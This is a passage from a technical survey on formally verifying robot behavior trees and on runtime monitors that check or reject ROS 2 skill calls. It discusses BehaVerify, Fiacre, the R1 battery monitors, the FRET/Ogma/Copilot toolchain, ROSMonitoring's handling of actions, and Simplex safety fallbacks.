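Their tool finds this by translating the tree into a Boolean formula. The formula has a solution exactly when the tree allows a sequence with an unmet precondition, and the solution identifies that sequence. The bottle example has four such sequences. Each check took less than a tenth of a second on the trees they tried. A tree for the kitchen robot that could reach "navigate" without stowing the arm would fail the same check if the entry for "navigate" lists a stowed arm as a precondition.

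The proof assumes simplified skills, where success has exactly the listed effects, failure changes nothing, and each skill takes one time step. But a real drive that fails halfway leaves the robot in the corridor, and a failed "stow arm" can leave the arm half folded. Giunchiglia and colleagues therefore still want each skill's conditions monitored during the run. An executable tree can still return failure, because the proof only rules out calling a skill when its preconditions don't hold.

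Köckemann and colleagues look for similar errors with an automated planner. A planner searches for actions that reach a goal, and here the goal is a fault in which a node runs without the data it needs. Any plan it finds is a list of successes and failures that reproduces the fault. The method tests one requirement at a time, after removing the parts of the tree that cannot affect it. This makes it fast enough for trees with more than 3,000 nodes, and it checked almost all of these trees in less than a second.

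Köckemann and colleagues tested the planner on behavior trees from Magazino, a German company whose robots pick items from warehouse shelves. It found only minor problems, as they expected, since several hundred robots were already using these trees every day. They report, however, that such bugs often reach deployed robots and go unnoticed for days or weeks. The bugs tend to be in branches that run only after something unusual happens. A missing "arm stowed?" check in a recovery branch would be just as easy to overlook.

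The method can also test the order of skills. An engineer could enter "stow arm" as the producer of "arm stowed" and "navigate" as the node that needs it. In the published evaluation, data counts as available as soon as its producer starts, so the test would allow the robot to drive even if "stow arm" failed. The formal definition lets the engineer require that "stow arm" succeed first. The test would still miss a case where another program unfolds the arm later.

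### Proving rules about whole runs

Rules such as "a critical battery leads to a landing" need a model checker. Serbinowska and Johnson (2022), in *BehaVerify*, introduced a tool that turns py_trees trees into models for nuXmv, an existing model checker, and verified LTL rules on a model with over 100 nodes. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in a later paper also called *BehaVerify*, describe the current version, in which the user specifies the tree, its variables, the rules and how the surroundings can change between ticks. For the kitchen robot, the description of the surroundings would have to state that the arm may unfold at any tick. If the model instead lets the arm move only when the tree commands it, the tool can prove that the arm never unfolds during a drive, even though another program can still unfold it on the real robot.

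One of their examples is a drone that flies in an arbitrary direction at each tick. The rule that it eventually reaches its goal is false, because it could fly back and forth between two squares forever, but the rule that it can always still reach the goal is true. The second rule is written in computation tree logic (CTL), which BehaVerify also accepts. The difference matters for a battery rule, since a robot that can always still reach its charger may never go there.

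The tool is fast because it treats a whole tick as one step of the model. With a simpler translation that uses one step per node visited, checking an LTL rule took 35 seconds on a tree of 135 nodes and exceeded the five-minute limit at 263. With whole ticks, the check took 4 seconds for 263 nodes and about two and a half minutes for 2,055. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (2024) reports that, on a different benchmark, nuXmv needed 32 seconds for a BehaVerify model with 20,000 nodes. Under the whole-tick translation, the number of states depends on the variables and their possible values rather than on the number of nodes. An arm pose with three named values adds few states, while seven joint angles in fine steps may add too many to check.

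A leaf can also contain a neural network. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two networks to steer a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10 by 10 grid, and tabulated each network's output for all 10,000 possible inputs. One network had reproduced its training data perfectly, the other with 99.95% accuracy. BehaVerify proved that neither network would steer the drone into an obstacle. It also proved that the drone always reaches its goal with the first network, but with the second it found a run in which the drone stops and never moves again.

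Ingrand (2025), in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, translates behavior trees into Fiacre, a formal language that can represent time. Each node becomes a small automaton. The model checker covers every result a leaf is allowed to return, so a proof holds for every combination of successes and failures. For the same reason, it may report counterexamples that could never happen in reality.

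Ingrand's main example is a drone that surveys an area. The model has about 49 million reachable states, which took an hour and a quarter to build. He then proved, among other rules, that the drone attempts to land if its battery is critical, that it heads for the charging station if the battery is low, and that it never selects a flight level above six metres. With one unit of time per node, he also proved that the attempt to land follows within two units. The proof shows that the tree starts the landing skill, but not that the drone reaches the ground.

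He also checked one of Nav2's navigation trees, which has 172 million reachable states, and the check took more than an hour and a half. That is too slow to prove each new version of a tree that a planner changes during the task. Some small trees cannot be checked at all, because parallel nodes and loops can multiply the number of states.

The same Fiacre model can control the robot through an engine called Hippo, which runs it in place of the usual behavior tree library, connected to the real skills and sensors. This avoids a mismatch between the tree in the proof and the tree on the robot. BehaVerify can generate py_trees code for the same reason. Serbinowska and colleagues equate a py_trees sequence with BehaviorTree.CPP's reactive sequence, so a proof for their tree does not apply to a BehaviorTree.CPP tree with a plain Sequence, which tests the arm only once.

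| Method | What a successful check proves | What it assumes about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional behavior trees | No allowed sequence reaches a skill with an unmet precondition | Success has exactly the listed effects, and failure has none |
| Planning-based tests | No allowed sequence reaches a node before the data or step it needs | The listed producers are complete, and nothing else removes what they produce |
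| BehaVerify | The rule holds in every run of the modelled tree and surroundings | The surroundings change only between ticks and only in the ways the user has described |
| Fiacre translation | The rule holds for every combination of results from the leaves | The code behind each leaf reports the real situation correctly |

None of these methods examines the code inside the condition "arm stowed?". If that code returns success while the arm is extended, the tree can pass all four checks and still let the robot drive.

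### Monitoring a robot's battery

Colledanchise and colleagues ran an experiment that involved this kind of bug. When the battery of their humanoid robot, R1, falls below 30%, the robot breaks off its errand, drives to a charging station, waits until the battery is full and then resumes. The behavior tree has conditions for the battery level, whether the battery is charging and whether the robot has arrived. Its skills are driving to the destination, driving to the charger and waiting for a user to plug in the cable.

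The researchers wrote two rules for this robot:

- **The 20% rule:** the battery level must never fall below 20%. They assumed that about 10% of the battery is enough to reach the charger from anywhere, so a robot that leaves at 30% should arrive with at least 20%.
- **The recharging rule:** if the battery is at 30% or less while the robot is driving to its destination, a command to drive to the charging station must follow within a set number of ticks.

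The recharging rule originally required the robot to go to the charger "eventually". No monitor can ever show that the robot has broken this rule, so the researchers added a deadline, using a language based on a timed logic related to LTL. The rules refer only to messages between programs, such as the value that the battery reader sends to the battery skill.

Each monitor is a small automaton. The one for the 20% rule waits for the battery skill to request a value and then for the reader's answer. If the answer is 20% or more, it returns to waiting. Otherwise it enters a failure state. The monitor for the recharging rule works as follows:

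1. It waits until the navigation software reports that the robot is driving to its destination.
2. It waits for a battery value. If the value is above 30%, it keeps watching.
3. If the value is 30% or less, it sets a timer to the permitted number of ticks.
4. It lowers the timer by one at every tick. If the command to drive to the charger comes in time, the monitor starts again from the beginning. If the timer reaches zero first, the monitor enters an error state.

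The monitors receive the messages through YARP, the software that connects the robot's programs, without changing them. *A Toolchain to Design, Execute, and Monitor Robots Behaviors* (Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues, 2021) explains that the automata were designed by hand, although software could generate them for common types of rule.

Three experiments each included a deliberate fault. In the first, a simulation, the battery level was set by hand to 10% during the drive. The tree sent the robot to the charger, and the monitor for the 20% rule reported the violation when the next value arrived.

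In the second simulation, they put a bug in the skill that implements the condition "battery level above 30%", so that it returned success at any level above 20%. With the battery set to 25%, the condition succeeded and the robot kept driving to its destination. The monitor for the recharging rule entered its error state because it had received a value below 30% and no command to drive to the charger.

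This is the most useful of the three results for preconditions. The tree had the correct condition in the correct place, so a proof that assumed the condition's result was correct would have passed. The monitor caught the bug because it used the battery reader's value, not the result the condition node computed from it. If the reader had reported 80%, the monitor would have missed the problem too. A monitor for the arm should likewise compute "arm stowed" from the joint positions with its own code.

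The third experiment used the real R1. When the battery fell below 30%, the robot set off for the charger, but a person playing a malicious user kept driving it elsewhere with a joypad. The battery reached 19%, and the monitor reported a violation of the 20% rule. The tree and its skills had worked correctly, but the assumption that a robot that leaves with 30% will arrive with 20% had failed. Verification on a model without a joypad would not have tested that assumption.

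In all three experiments the monitor only reported the violation. Nothing connected its error state to the tree, so in the second experiment the robot kept driving with its battery at 25%. An "arm stowed" monitor of this type would warn the user while the arm was already moving toward the door frame.

### Monitors that the tree can react to

Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues put the monitor inside the tree. The user writes an LTL rule, chooses where in the tree to evaluate it, and specifies what the tree should do for each verdict. After a violation, the tree can start a contingency, such as a slower or safer version of the skill, and reset the monitor so it can detect the next violation.

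Such a monitor keeps track of earlier states, so it can detect, for example, that the arm has moved twice during one drive. An ordinary condition node such as "Arm stowed?" checks only the current state.

The example is again a drone on a grid. It normally flies two squares at a time, which is faster, but it can hit an obstacle or keep overshooting its goal and turning back forever. The first rule is that the drone never occupies the same square as an obstacle, and the second is that it always eventually reaches its goal. A monitor could detect a breach of the obstacle rule only after the crash, and could never detect a breach of the goal rule.

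The monitor therefore checks two substitute rules: the planned move must not end on an obstacle, and the drone must not reverse direction from one move to the next. If the planned move breaks either rule, the drone flies only one square. In the overshooting case, this shorter move takes it out of the loop. The monitor checks the move before the drone makes it, so the tree can still prevent the damage. A precondition check on "navigate" has the same advantage.

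Serbinowska and colleagues then used nuXmv to verify the tree and its monitors together. They proved that the drone with both monitors never enters an obstacle's square. Without the obstacle monitor, they found a run that ends in a crash, and without the reversal monitor, one in which the drone flies back and forth forever. Proving that the drone always reaches its goal was much harder. It took about 25 minutes on a 9 by 9 grid, their easiest, and they did not complete it for any other grid. They do not claim that the two substitute rules would protect every drone controller.

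For comparison, they built the same monitors with Copilot, NASA's monitor generator. Over 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 moves each, the two kinds of monitor took similar time, and Copilot's files were smaller. Copilot's obstacle monitor worked as intended, but its reversal monitor reported each violation one step late, a delay that Copilot's tutorial documents. This hardly matters for a log file, but it does for a contingency, because the drone has already turned round when the report arrives. The tree accepts monitors from other tools, so the researchers could also combine Copilot's obstacle monitor with their own reversal monitor.

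### From structured English to a monitor

Many engineers do not write LTL, and a small mistake in a formula is hard to see. Three NASA tools let them start from restricted English instead. The engineer writes the rule in FRET, Ogma translates FRET's output into a monitor specification, and Copilot turns that specification into C code.

Perez and colleagues demonstrate this with a drone that may draw too much electrical current in strong wind and run out of energy before it arrives. FRET divides the rule into six fields:

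| Field | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Scope | none, so the rule always applies |
| Condition | current and wind speed have both been above their limits for 10 seconds |
| Component | the ROS component |
| Shall | "shall", a fixed word |
| Timing | within 10 seconds |
| Response | the current is at or below its limit |

FRET translates this into metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators of LTL. It produces one formula about the future and one about the past. Ogma uses the one about the past because a monitor can't wait for future events, but it can check whether a condition from ten seconds ago still has no response. The C code from Copilot always finishes in a predictable time, which makes it suitable for small embedded computers.

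To connect the monitor to a robot, Ogma generates a ROS 2 node. The engineer supplies a file that lists the topic and data type for each variable. The node subscribes to these topics and re-evaluates its rules whenever a new value arrives. If the robot breaks a rule, the node publishes a message on a topic reserved for that rule, and a second generated node logs the message. The monitor node reads only from topics, so on the kitchen robot, other programs would have to publish "navigation requested" and "arm stowed" as topics.

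The node detects and reports violations, and an engineer who wants the system to respond to a violation has to write another program that subscribes to these reports. By contrast, ROSMonitoring, the framework that Paltrinieri and Ferrando use, can withhold a message that breaks a rule. RTLola, another monitoring language, computes with streams of values, as Copilot does.

In the version Perez and colleagues describe, the monitor sends an empty message when a rule is violated and no message otherwise. A crashed monitor therefore can't be distinguished from a satisfied rule unless another program checks that the monitor is still running. NASA's *Runtime Verification with Ogma* warns that failures and delays in the monitoring software can affect other parts of a system and endanger the whole mission.

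### A correct monitor for the wrong rule

All these methods check the rule as written. When Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues tested BehaVerify on Ingrand's drone, they rebuilt his tree as closely as they could and added their own rule that the landing skill must be active whenever the tree runs with a critical battery. This rule was false, although Ingrand had proved that a critical battery leads to an attempt to land.

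The reason is a sequence with memory. When the battery is low, the drone flies to the charging station, and the sequence does not test the battery again during the flight. If the battery becomes critical on the way, the drone does not land. Ingrand's rule applies only after the tree has measured the battery as critical, which cannot happen during this flight, so his proof was correct even though the rule did not cover the dangerous case. According to Serbinowska and colleagues, his method could also have expressed the stricter rule.

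The 20% rule for R1 has a similar gap. Its formal version requires a value of at least 20 only when the battery reader's response is marked "ok". A reader that returns only errors therefore never breaks the rule, even if the battery goes flat. To close the gap, a second rule would have to require an "ok" response at regular intervals.

Time limits are another source of error. FRET counts the ten seconds in the wind example as ten time steps, but the generated ROS 2 node evaluates its rules every time a message arrives. If each evaluation counts as one step and 20 messages arrive per second, the ten-second limit expires after half a second.

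Some tools help find such mistakes. According to NASA, FRET shows the formal meaning of each rule in several forms and checks whether a set of rules is consistent. Its simulator lets the engineer try a rule on examples. But a consistent rule can still be wrong, and only a person who knows the robot can judge that.

The rule at the start of this section is an example. The robot with the Husky base may drive with its arm in the STOWED or CARRY pose, and it needs CARRY to transport a box. If an engineer defines "the arm is stowed" as the STOWED pose, a monitor that correctly enforces the rule will reject every delivery. A language model that derives the LTL formula from the English sentence could make the same mistake, because the sentence does not mention CARRY.

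## Monitors that reject skill calls in ROS 2

To stop a robot from driving off with its arm extended, a monitor has to receive the drive request before Nav2 does and either forward or reject it. A monitor that only observes messages can't do this. ROS programs normally exchange messages directly, so an engineer first has to reroute the request through the monitor.

### Getting between two programs

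In ROS 1, the predecessor of ROS 2, a central program called the Master gives each subscriber the address of its publisher. *ROSRV* (Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, 2014) puts another program, RVMaster, in front of the Master. RVMaster gives the subscriber the address of a monitor instead, and a firewall hides the real Master from every program except RVMaster. The robot's own code does not have to change.

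The test robot, the LandShark, is an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun, and nothing in its software prevented it from shooting itself. The monitor added a precondition for firing. It reads the tilt of the gun from the joint positions and stores whether the angle is safe. When a trigger message arrives, the monitor forwards it only if the stored value is true. The value starts as false, so the gun can't fire before the first joint reading. But if the readings stop later, the monitor keeps using the last value.

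A ROSRV monitor can also change a message, for example to reduce an acceleration that could tip the vehicle over. Monitoring added a few milliseconds of delay to messages when just over ten programs were running.

ROSRV did not keep up with ROS. Its last version worked only with a ROS release whose support ended in 2014, and ROS 2 has no Master to replace. In 2020, Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, in *ROSMonitoring*, used a more portable method called remapping, a standard ROS feature that gives a channel a different name when a program starts. In their introductory example, a "talker" publishes on the topic "chatter" and a "listener" subscribes to it. Remapping makes the talker publish on "chatter_mon", where the listener can't hear it. The monitor subscribes to the new topic and republishes the permitted messages on the old one:

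```
talker --(chatter_mon)--> monitor --(chatter)--> listener
                           |   ^
                     event |   | verdict
                           v   |
                           oracle
```

The oracle is the program that holds the formal rule and returns the verdict.

### Configuration, log mode and filter mode

The engineer lists the channels to monitor in a configuration file. ROSMonitoring uses this file to generate the monitor as a Python program and to add the remappings to the launch files, which start the robot's programs. The monitor converts each message into JSON and sends it to the oracle over a network connection. Any program that accepts JSON and returns a verdict can serve as the oracle, so a team can change the rule language without changing the part that handles ROS. Ferrando and colleagues supply two oracles, one of which accepts LTL and its timed variants.

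Each channel has one of two modes. In log mode, the monitor records the messages, and they reach the receiver even if they break the rule. In filter mode, the monitor waits for the oracle's verdict and withholds any message that breaks the rule. It can also publish a warning that contains the message, the broken rule and the time.

The engineer also chooses whether to remap the sender or the receiver. In a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover, Ferrando and colleagues remapped the receiver because the drive commands came from a person, not from a program that a launch file could remap. Anything sent to the original topic then went to the monitor. It discarded commands with speeds above 10 in turns or 15 straight ahead to keep the rover from rolling over.

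Log mode is useful when another program will handle the violation. CONVINCE's *MOON (MOnitoring ONline)* describes MOON, a monitoring tool built on ROSMonitoring that notifies other tools of violations so that they can change the robot's plan. MOON can also compare the running robot with the model that engineers used at design time, which would help detect when a proof no longer applies. In CONVINCE's *MOON Tutorial*, the monitor runs alongside a simulated robot with a behavior tree and publishes its verdicts on a topic. The tree could react to these verdicts if one of its condition nodes read that topic.

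### Services and the order of messages

The 2020 version of ROSMonitoring could monitor only topics. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Saadat, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) added services. The monitor receives the client's request in place of the server and checks it. If the request breaks the rule, the monitor returns an error without calling the server. Otherwise it forwards the request to the server, receives the response and checks that too.

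They also dealt with messages that arrive in the wrong order. ROS generally preserves the order within a topic, but not between topics. Suppose the kitchen robot's arm starts to unfold and the planner requests a drive a moment later. If the request reaches the monitor before the new joint positions do, the monitor still has the old pose and lets the robot drive.

Version 2.0 can restore the order in which programs sent their messages. It keeps a separate queue for each channel, waits until every queue contains a message, sends the oldest one to the oracle, and repeats. In a test with a drone's battery software, monitoring with this feature always gave the correct verdict. Without it, every run had frequent false reports of violations because status messages overtook the battery readings they referred to.

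Sorting messages from several channels together delays them. One of the drone's channels carried requests to change the warning lights, which the software sent only when the battery status changed. After the first request, the monitor held back messages from the other channels until the battery had fallen to 40% and the next request arrived. The kitchen robot could even wait forever if its monitor sorted joint positions, drive requests and gripper requests together. The monitor could not release a drive request until a gripper request also arrived, and the planner might send that gripper request only after the drive.

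Saadat and colleagues avoided such a deadlock in their test by changing how the battery software called the lights, and they plan to add timeouts. They implemented the sorting only for ROS 1, so version 2.0 can monitor services in ROS 2 but does not reorder messages there.

### Why one action needs five channels

Many robot skills, including navigation and arm movement, are ROS 2 actions, but version 2.0 did not support actions, and most other monitoring tools don't either. For example, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues connect their monitor to topics and services in *A ROS Adapter for RTLola*. They tested it on an unmanned aircraft to reduce false detections of people near the landing site.

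An action looks like a single interface to the programmer, but ROS 2 builds it from three services and two topics:

| Channel | Type | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| send_goal | service | the client's goal and the server's acceptance or rejection |
| cancel_goal | service | a request to cancel one or more goals, and the answer |
| get_result | service | a request for the final result, and the result |
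| feedback | topic | progress reports during the task |
| status | topic | the state of active and recently finished goals |

Every goal has a unique identifier, which appears in the messages on all five channels. A monitor needs it because goals can overlap. For example, the planner might send the robot to the kitchen and, halfway there, to the hall. The server in the example in ROS's *Understanding actions* aborts the first goal when a second one arrives, but other servers may reject the second or queue it. If the monitor ignored the identifiers, it could mistake the end of the kitchen goal for the end of all driving and allow the gripper to open while the robot was on its way to the hall.

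In 2026, Paltrinieri and Ferrando extended ROSMonitoring to actions. The engineer enters the action's name and type, the mode, and the programs that act as client and server. The generator produces the monitor's proxies, or stand-ins, for the action's five channels. The monitor labels each message with the goal's identifier and the step it belongs to, such as "start request" or "feedback". It keeps a list of accepted goals and removes a goal when its result has passed through or the server has confirmed its cancellation.

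Developers who only need to record an action's traffic can instead use a built-in feature of recent ROS 2 versions, which publishes the traffic for them to read. The feature is off by default, the programs at both ends have to enable it, and it can't block anything.

### Rejecting, cancelling and withholding

The monitor can't simply drop a goal request that breaks a rule, because the client would keep waiting for an answer. It has to return a valid rejection, as the server itself would. Each step of an action needs its own reaction in filter mode:

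| What breaks the rule | What the monitor does | What happens to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Request to start a goal | returns a rejection and does not call the server | the skill never starts |
| Server's acceptance of a goal | sends the server a cancel request, then returns a rejection to the client | the skill may start, and stops if the server accepts the cancellation |
| Feedback or status | tries to cancel the goal and withholds the message | the skill stops if the server accepts the cancellation |
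| Request for the result | returns the status "unknown" | nothing changes |
| Result | returns the status "aborted" | nothing changes, because the task is over |
| Client's cancel request | withholds it and returns an error | the skill continues |
| Server's answer to a cancel request | repeats the cancel request and returns an error to the client | the skill stops if the server accepts the cancellation |

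Only the first reaction suits a precondition, because the robot has not moved yet. Once the server has accepted the goal, only a cancellation can stop the skill. If the monitor withheld the feedback, the robot would keep driving and the client could no longer track its progress. Withholding the acceptance would be worse, because the client would not know that the robot was driving.

According to ROS's *Actions*, the documentation of the Python interface, the server can accept or reject a cancel request, and by default it rejects them all. It also accepts every goal by default. A Python skill that keeps both defaults therefore starts on any request, and no monitor can cancel it. If a monitor rejects a goal after the server has accepted it, the client receives a rejection while the robot carries out the goal. Engineers should test cancellation for each skill before relying on it.

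Even when cancellation works, the client can misread the result. A rejection usually means that nothing has happened, but after a late cancellation the robot may have moved a short distance. The rejection also doesn't include the rule that the request broke, which the monitor publishes in a separate warning. Without that warning, a planner can't determine that it should fold the arm rather than resend the request.

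Enforcing an invariant such as "the arm stays folded during the drive" requires canceling the drive after a violation. The monitor could check the invariant whenever Nav2 sends feedback. Detecting a violation could then take as long as the interval between two feedback messages, instead of the interval between two ticks as in a behavior tree, plus the time the oracle needs. As with a behavior tree, the robot would still need some distance to stop.

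### Three rules for a robot with an arm

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the extension on the simulated robot with the Husky base and the Kinova arm. They left the code of Nav2 and MoveIt 2 unchanged and wrote three rules in LTL that must always hold:

| Rule | Formula | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | □(nav_request → (arm_stowed ∨ arm_carry)) | two permitted drives |
| P2 | □(arm_request → ¬navigation_active) | one arm movement requested during a drive |
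| P3 | □(gripper_open_request → ¬navigation_active) | one gripper opening requested during a drive |

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Each request predicate is true only at the moment of the request. "Navigation_active" becomes true when Nav2 accepts a drive and false when Nav2 reports that the drive has ended, whether or not it succeeded.

In the first scenario, the arm was in the STOWED pose when the robot started a five-metre drive. During the drive, MoveIt 2 received a request to move the arm to the READY pose. Without the monitor, the arm moved while the robot was driving. With the monitor, MoveIt 2 still planned the movement, but the monitor rejected the resulting goal before it reached the arm's controller. The robot continued to the same destination, and the monitor allowed the arm to move after the drive.

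In the second scenario, the robot had earlier dropped its box while driving. This time the monitor rejected the request to open the gripper, and the robot kept hold of the box and drove on.

These two runs show that a monitor can reject one skill call without disturbing another skill that is already running. They don't show it blocking a drive, because the arm was in a permitted pose when the drive began in both scenarios, so P1 never had to reject anything. The monitor would reject a drive in the same way as an arm or gripper call, but the runs did not test whether the oracle detects a bad pose, such as an arm stopped halfway between STOWED and READY. They did not test cancellation either, because all three rules apply to requests that the monitor can reject before a skill starts.

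The rules also leave gaps. As the first section described, P1 can pass an arm that has only just begun to unfold. The definition of "navigation_active" may leave a second gap, because Nav2 needs a moment to accept a drive request and P2 still permits arm movement until it does. An arm request that arrives in this interval could start the arm moving just as the base starts.

An engineer could close both gaps. The oracle could treat a drive as active from the moment the monitor forwards the request. It could also track arm movements the way it tracks drives, so that P1 could require that no arm movement is in progress.

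If Nav2 crashes during a drive, it never reports that the drive has ended, so "navigation_active" stays true and the monitor keeps rejecting arm and gripper requests until somebody resets the oracle. This is inconvenient but safe in most situations. P2 is less helpful if the arm unfolds during a drive for some other reason, because it also rejects requests to fold the arm again until the planner stops the base. In the stow-then-drive tree from the section on behavior trees, P2 would prevent the arm from starting to fold before the base has stopped, but the tree would have to retry "stow arm" after the rejection.

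Some dangers don't correspond to any active skill. Paltrinieri and Ferrando give the example of a robot gripping a fixed handle. The grasp has finished and the arm isn't moving, but driving off could still do damage. They plan to combine the monitor with a model of the robot's current state, which would record that the gripper is holding a fixed object.

A purpose-built controller could enforce the same three rules, but ROSMonitoring already contains the code for intercepting and rejecting goals. The engineer therefore writes only the rules and the code that computes their predicates.

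### What the monitor costs

To measure the cost, Paltrinieri and Ferrando replaced the robot with a very fast action that computes Fibonacci numbers. The server sends the growing sequence as feedback after each new number, so a longer sequence produces more and larger messages. They varied three quantities:

- the number of client-server pairs, from 1 to 20
- the number of goals for each pair, from 1 to 20
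- the length of the sequence, from 2 to 20 numbers

This gives 20 × 20 × 19 = 7,600 combinations, each run five times with the monitor and five times without it. The oracle approved every message without evaluating a rule, so the results cover only the overhead of intercepting messages and waiting for a reply. Evaluating a real rule would add to that overhead.

The median run took 6.52 times as long with the monitor as without it. In the largest configuration, 400 goals took 8.77 seconds instead of 0.88. The monitor added a median of 5.45 milliseconds per action for the shortest sequences and 16.80 milliseconds for the longest.

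The factor of 6.52 is of little use for predicting how much the monitor would slow a drive, because the Fibonacci action does almost no work of its own. In the largest configuration, each goal took about 2 milliseconds without the monitor, so an extra 20 milliseconds made it ten times slower. If the monitor adds 17 milliseconds to a drive of one minute, the drive takes 0.03% longer.

A minute of driving produces more feedback than a short sequence of numbers, but this hardly changes the result. The longest sequences produce about 18 more feedback messages than the shortest and take about 11 milliseconds more, or roughly 0.6 milliseconds per message. At ten messages a second, a one-minute drive would give the monitor about 0.4 seconds of extra work, spread over the minute. The robot doesn't wait for anyone to read its feedback, so the drive would not take longer.

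The delay that matters for a precondition is the time between the request and the start of the skill. The benchmark did not measure this delay separately, but it is only part of the added time per action. It would be negligible for a planner based on a language model, which may take one to three seconds before each call, but it could matter for a controller that sends hundreds of short goals a minute.

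A busy monitor is a greater concern. All the channels of one monitor share a single connection to the oracle, and each message has to wait its turn. The benchmark sent one goal at a time, so it did not test what happens when several skills compete for the connection. Ferrando and colleagues had tested heavier traffic in 2020, with ten programs publishing on ten topics:

| Messages per second | Result |
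|---|---|
| 1,000 | delay below 1 millisecond |
| 5,000 | almost four times slower with one monitor, about 9% slower with ten |
| 10,000 | too many even for ten monitors |

At 5,000 messages a second, the delay could reach several seconds, and violation reports also arrived late. Joint positions are a typical source of heavy traffic. If they queue for two seconds, P1's verdict on a drive request may depend on where the arm was two seconds earlier. Spreading the channels over several monitors helps with the load, but a rule about both the arm and the base requires one oracle to receive the messages from both. It may be easier to send the oracle fewer joint readings, or only changes of pose. Paltrinieri and Ferrando plan a faster version in C++ with the oracle built in.

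### Calls that never reach the monitor

A monitor can check only the traffic that passes through it. In the extension for actions, the launch files redirect goals from the clients named in the configuration file. A client missing from that list keeps using the original channel and reaches Nav2 directly. A developer can easily bypass the monitor by accident during a test by sending a goal from a terminal, which takes a single command described in the ROS documentation, because no launch file has redirected the terminal.

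Remapping the receiver, as on the simulated rover, is safer because any message sent to the usual name then goes to the monitor, regardless of the sender. The extension for actions uses the server's entry in the file only for feedback and status, so an engineer would have to set up this remapping separately for goals. A program could still send a goal to the server's new name, but it is unlikely to do so by mistake.

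The robot can also move without a NavigateToPose goal. A program can send a path directly to Nav2's path follower, and a joystick can publish velocity commands on "cmd_vel". P1, P2 and P3 cover neither case unless the engineer adds these channels to the configuration and broadens the definition of a drive request. Without these changes, P2 and P3 treat the robot as stationary while somebody steers it with a joystick, because Nav2 has not accepted a drive.

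Remapping does not protect against an attacker, so Huang and colleagues used a firewall that let the engineer specify which machines could publish on a topic or shut down other programs. On the LandShark, for example, only the operator's control unit could send trigger messages. The system identified machines by their network address, so it could not stop a malicious program on a trusted machine or a machine that faked its address.

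### When the oracle is slow or stops

In filter mode, the monitor forwards nothing until it has a verdict from the oracle. If the oracle hangs, new drive requests wait at the monitor and the robot stays where it is. This is the right outcome for a precondition, but the planner needs a time limit so that it doesn't wait forever.

The outcome is dangerous if the robot is already driving, because a configured action includes its cancel channel, and a client's request to stop also has to wait for the oracle. A faulty rule could also block that request, because the monitor withholds cancel requests that break a rule. The emergency stop must therefore not depend on the monitor.

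The engineer can also reduce the problem by setting the configuration to filter individual channels instead of the whole action. To enforce P1 to P3, the monitor needs to block only the channels that start goals. The oracle also needs Nav2's status messages, but log mode may be enough for those. Cancel requests could then go straight to Nav2. However, the monitor could no longer cancel a drive itself, so this arrangement suits preconditions better than invariants.

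The effect of a crash is harder to predict than that of a hang, because it depends on how the monitor's code handles the broken connection. If the monitor itself crashes, the redirected clients lose their route to the server, so they can't start a new drive or cancel the current one. Paltrinieri and Ferrando have not yet tested cancellation, late feedback or server failures.

### Advice for teams that want to use a monitor

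*Runtime Verification and Field-Based Testing for ROS-Based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) presents 20 guidelines compiled from research papers and open-source projects. A survey of developers and testers received 55 answers, and most respondents considered the guidelines useful and clear.

Several of the guidelines apply to a monitor for skill calls. Developers should provide a way to log and filter a program's messages from outside, since testers may not have access to its source code. They should give each program a single task, which makes it easier to isolate. They should also ensure that event timestamps never go backwards. Clocks on different computers can jump when they synchronise, and a monitor that sorts messages by time would then put them in the wrong order.

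Caldas and colleagues also advise teams to decide, before choosing a monitor, how much delay they can accept. The team measures how fast the robot's software reacts now and compares this with how fast it has to react. If a gripper must respond within 50 milliseconds and currently takes 30, the monitor can add at most 20. If the two times are almost equal, a monitor that holds up messages would add too much delay, though one that only records them might still be usable.

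Writing the rules is a separate problem. Respondents saw the value of formal rules but had more doubts about using them in their own projects. One wished testing teams could do such advanced work, but added, "Those are senior developers, not QA". A team therefore needs somebody who knows both the robot and the rule language.

The guidelines offer little help with what a monitor should do after a violation. Caldas and colleagues found that most monitoring tools don't support reactions such as enforcement. Respondents asked for guidance on reactions, but the researchers found no material to base it on. The 2026 extension partly fills this gap for actions by defining a reaction for each step. Whether to reject a call, cancel a running skill or only warn somebody still depends on the skill. Cancelling a drive usually leaves the robot standing safely in a corridor, but cancelling an arm movement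 may leave it holding a full cup in mid-air.

Another guideline recommends injecting faults to see how the system responds. Some respondents objected that this takes a lot of work and still misses many real faults, and one warned that certification bodies would never approve fault-injection code inside a safety system. In a simulator, however, a few such tests take little work. For the kitchen robot, an engineer could request a drive with the arm extended, send a drive goal from a terminal, and try to cancel a drive after stopping the oracle halfway through it.

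## Safety executives between the planner and the robot

After ROSMonitoring rejects a goal, the robot stays as it is. This suits a robot standing in a kitchen, but a drone denied permission for its next flight is still in the air and using up its battery, so something has to land it.

A safety executive, the layer between planner and robot, can respond to a command in up to four ways: allow it, block it, stop a movement that has already begun, or switch to a fallback such as landing. A fallback takes the most work because it has to start while the robot can still recover.

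### The Simplex pattern

Fallbacks usually follow the Simplex architecture, which gives the robot two controllers for the same task. The untrusted controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe, for example because it contains a neural network or comes from another company. The trusted controller is slower or more cautious, and simple enough to verify. A decision module chooses between them, and engineers have to verify it too. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

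The pattern works as follows:

1. The untrusted controller steers the robot.
2. At fixed intervals, the decision module reads the robot's state, such as its position and speed, and works out which states the robot could reach before the trusted controller takes over.
3. If the trusted controller could not rescue the robot from one of those states, the module switches to it immediately.
4. The trusted controller brings the robot back to safety.
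5. In some versions, the module then returns control to the untrusted controller.

The trusted controller can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, it is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

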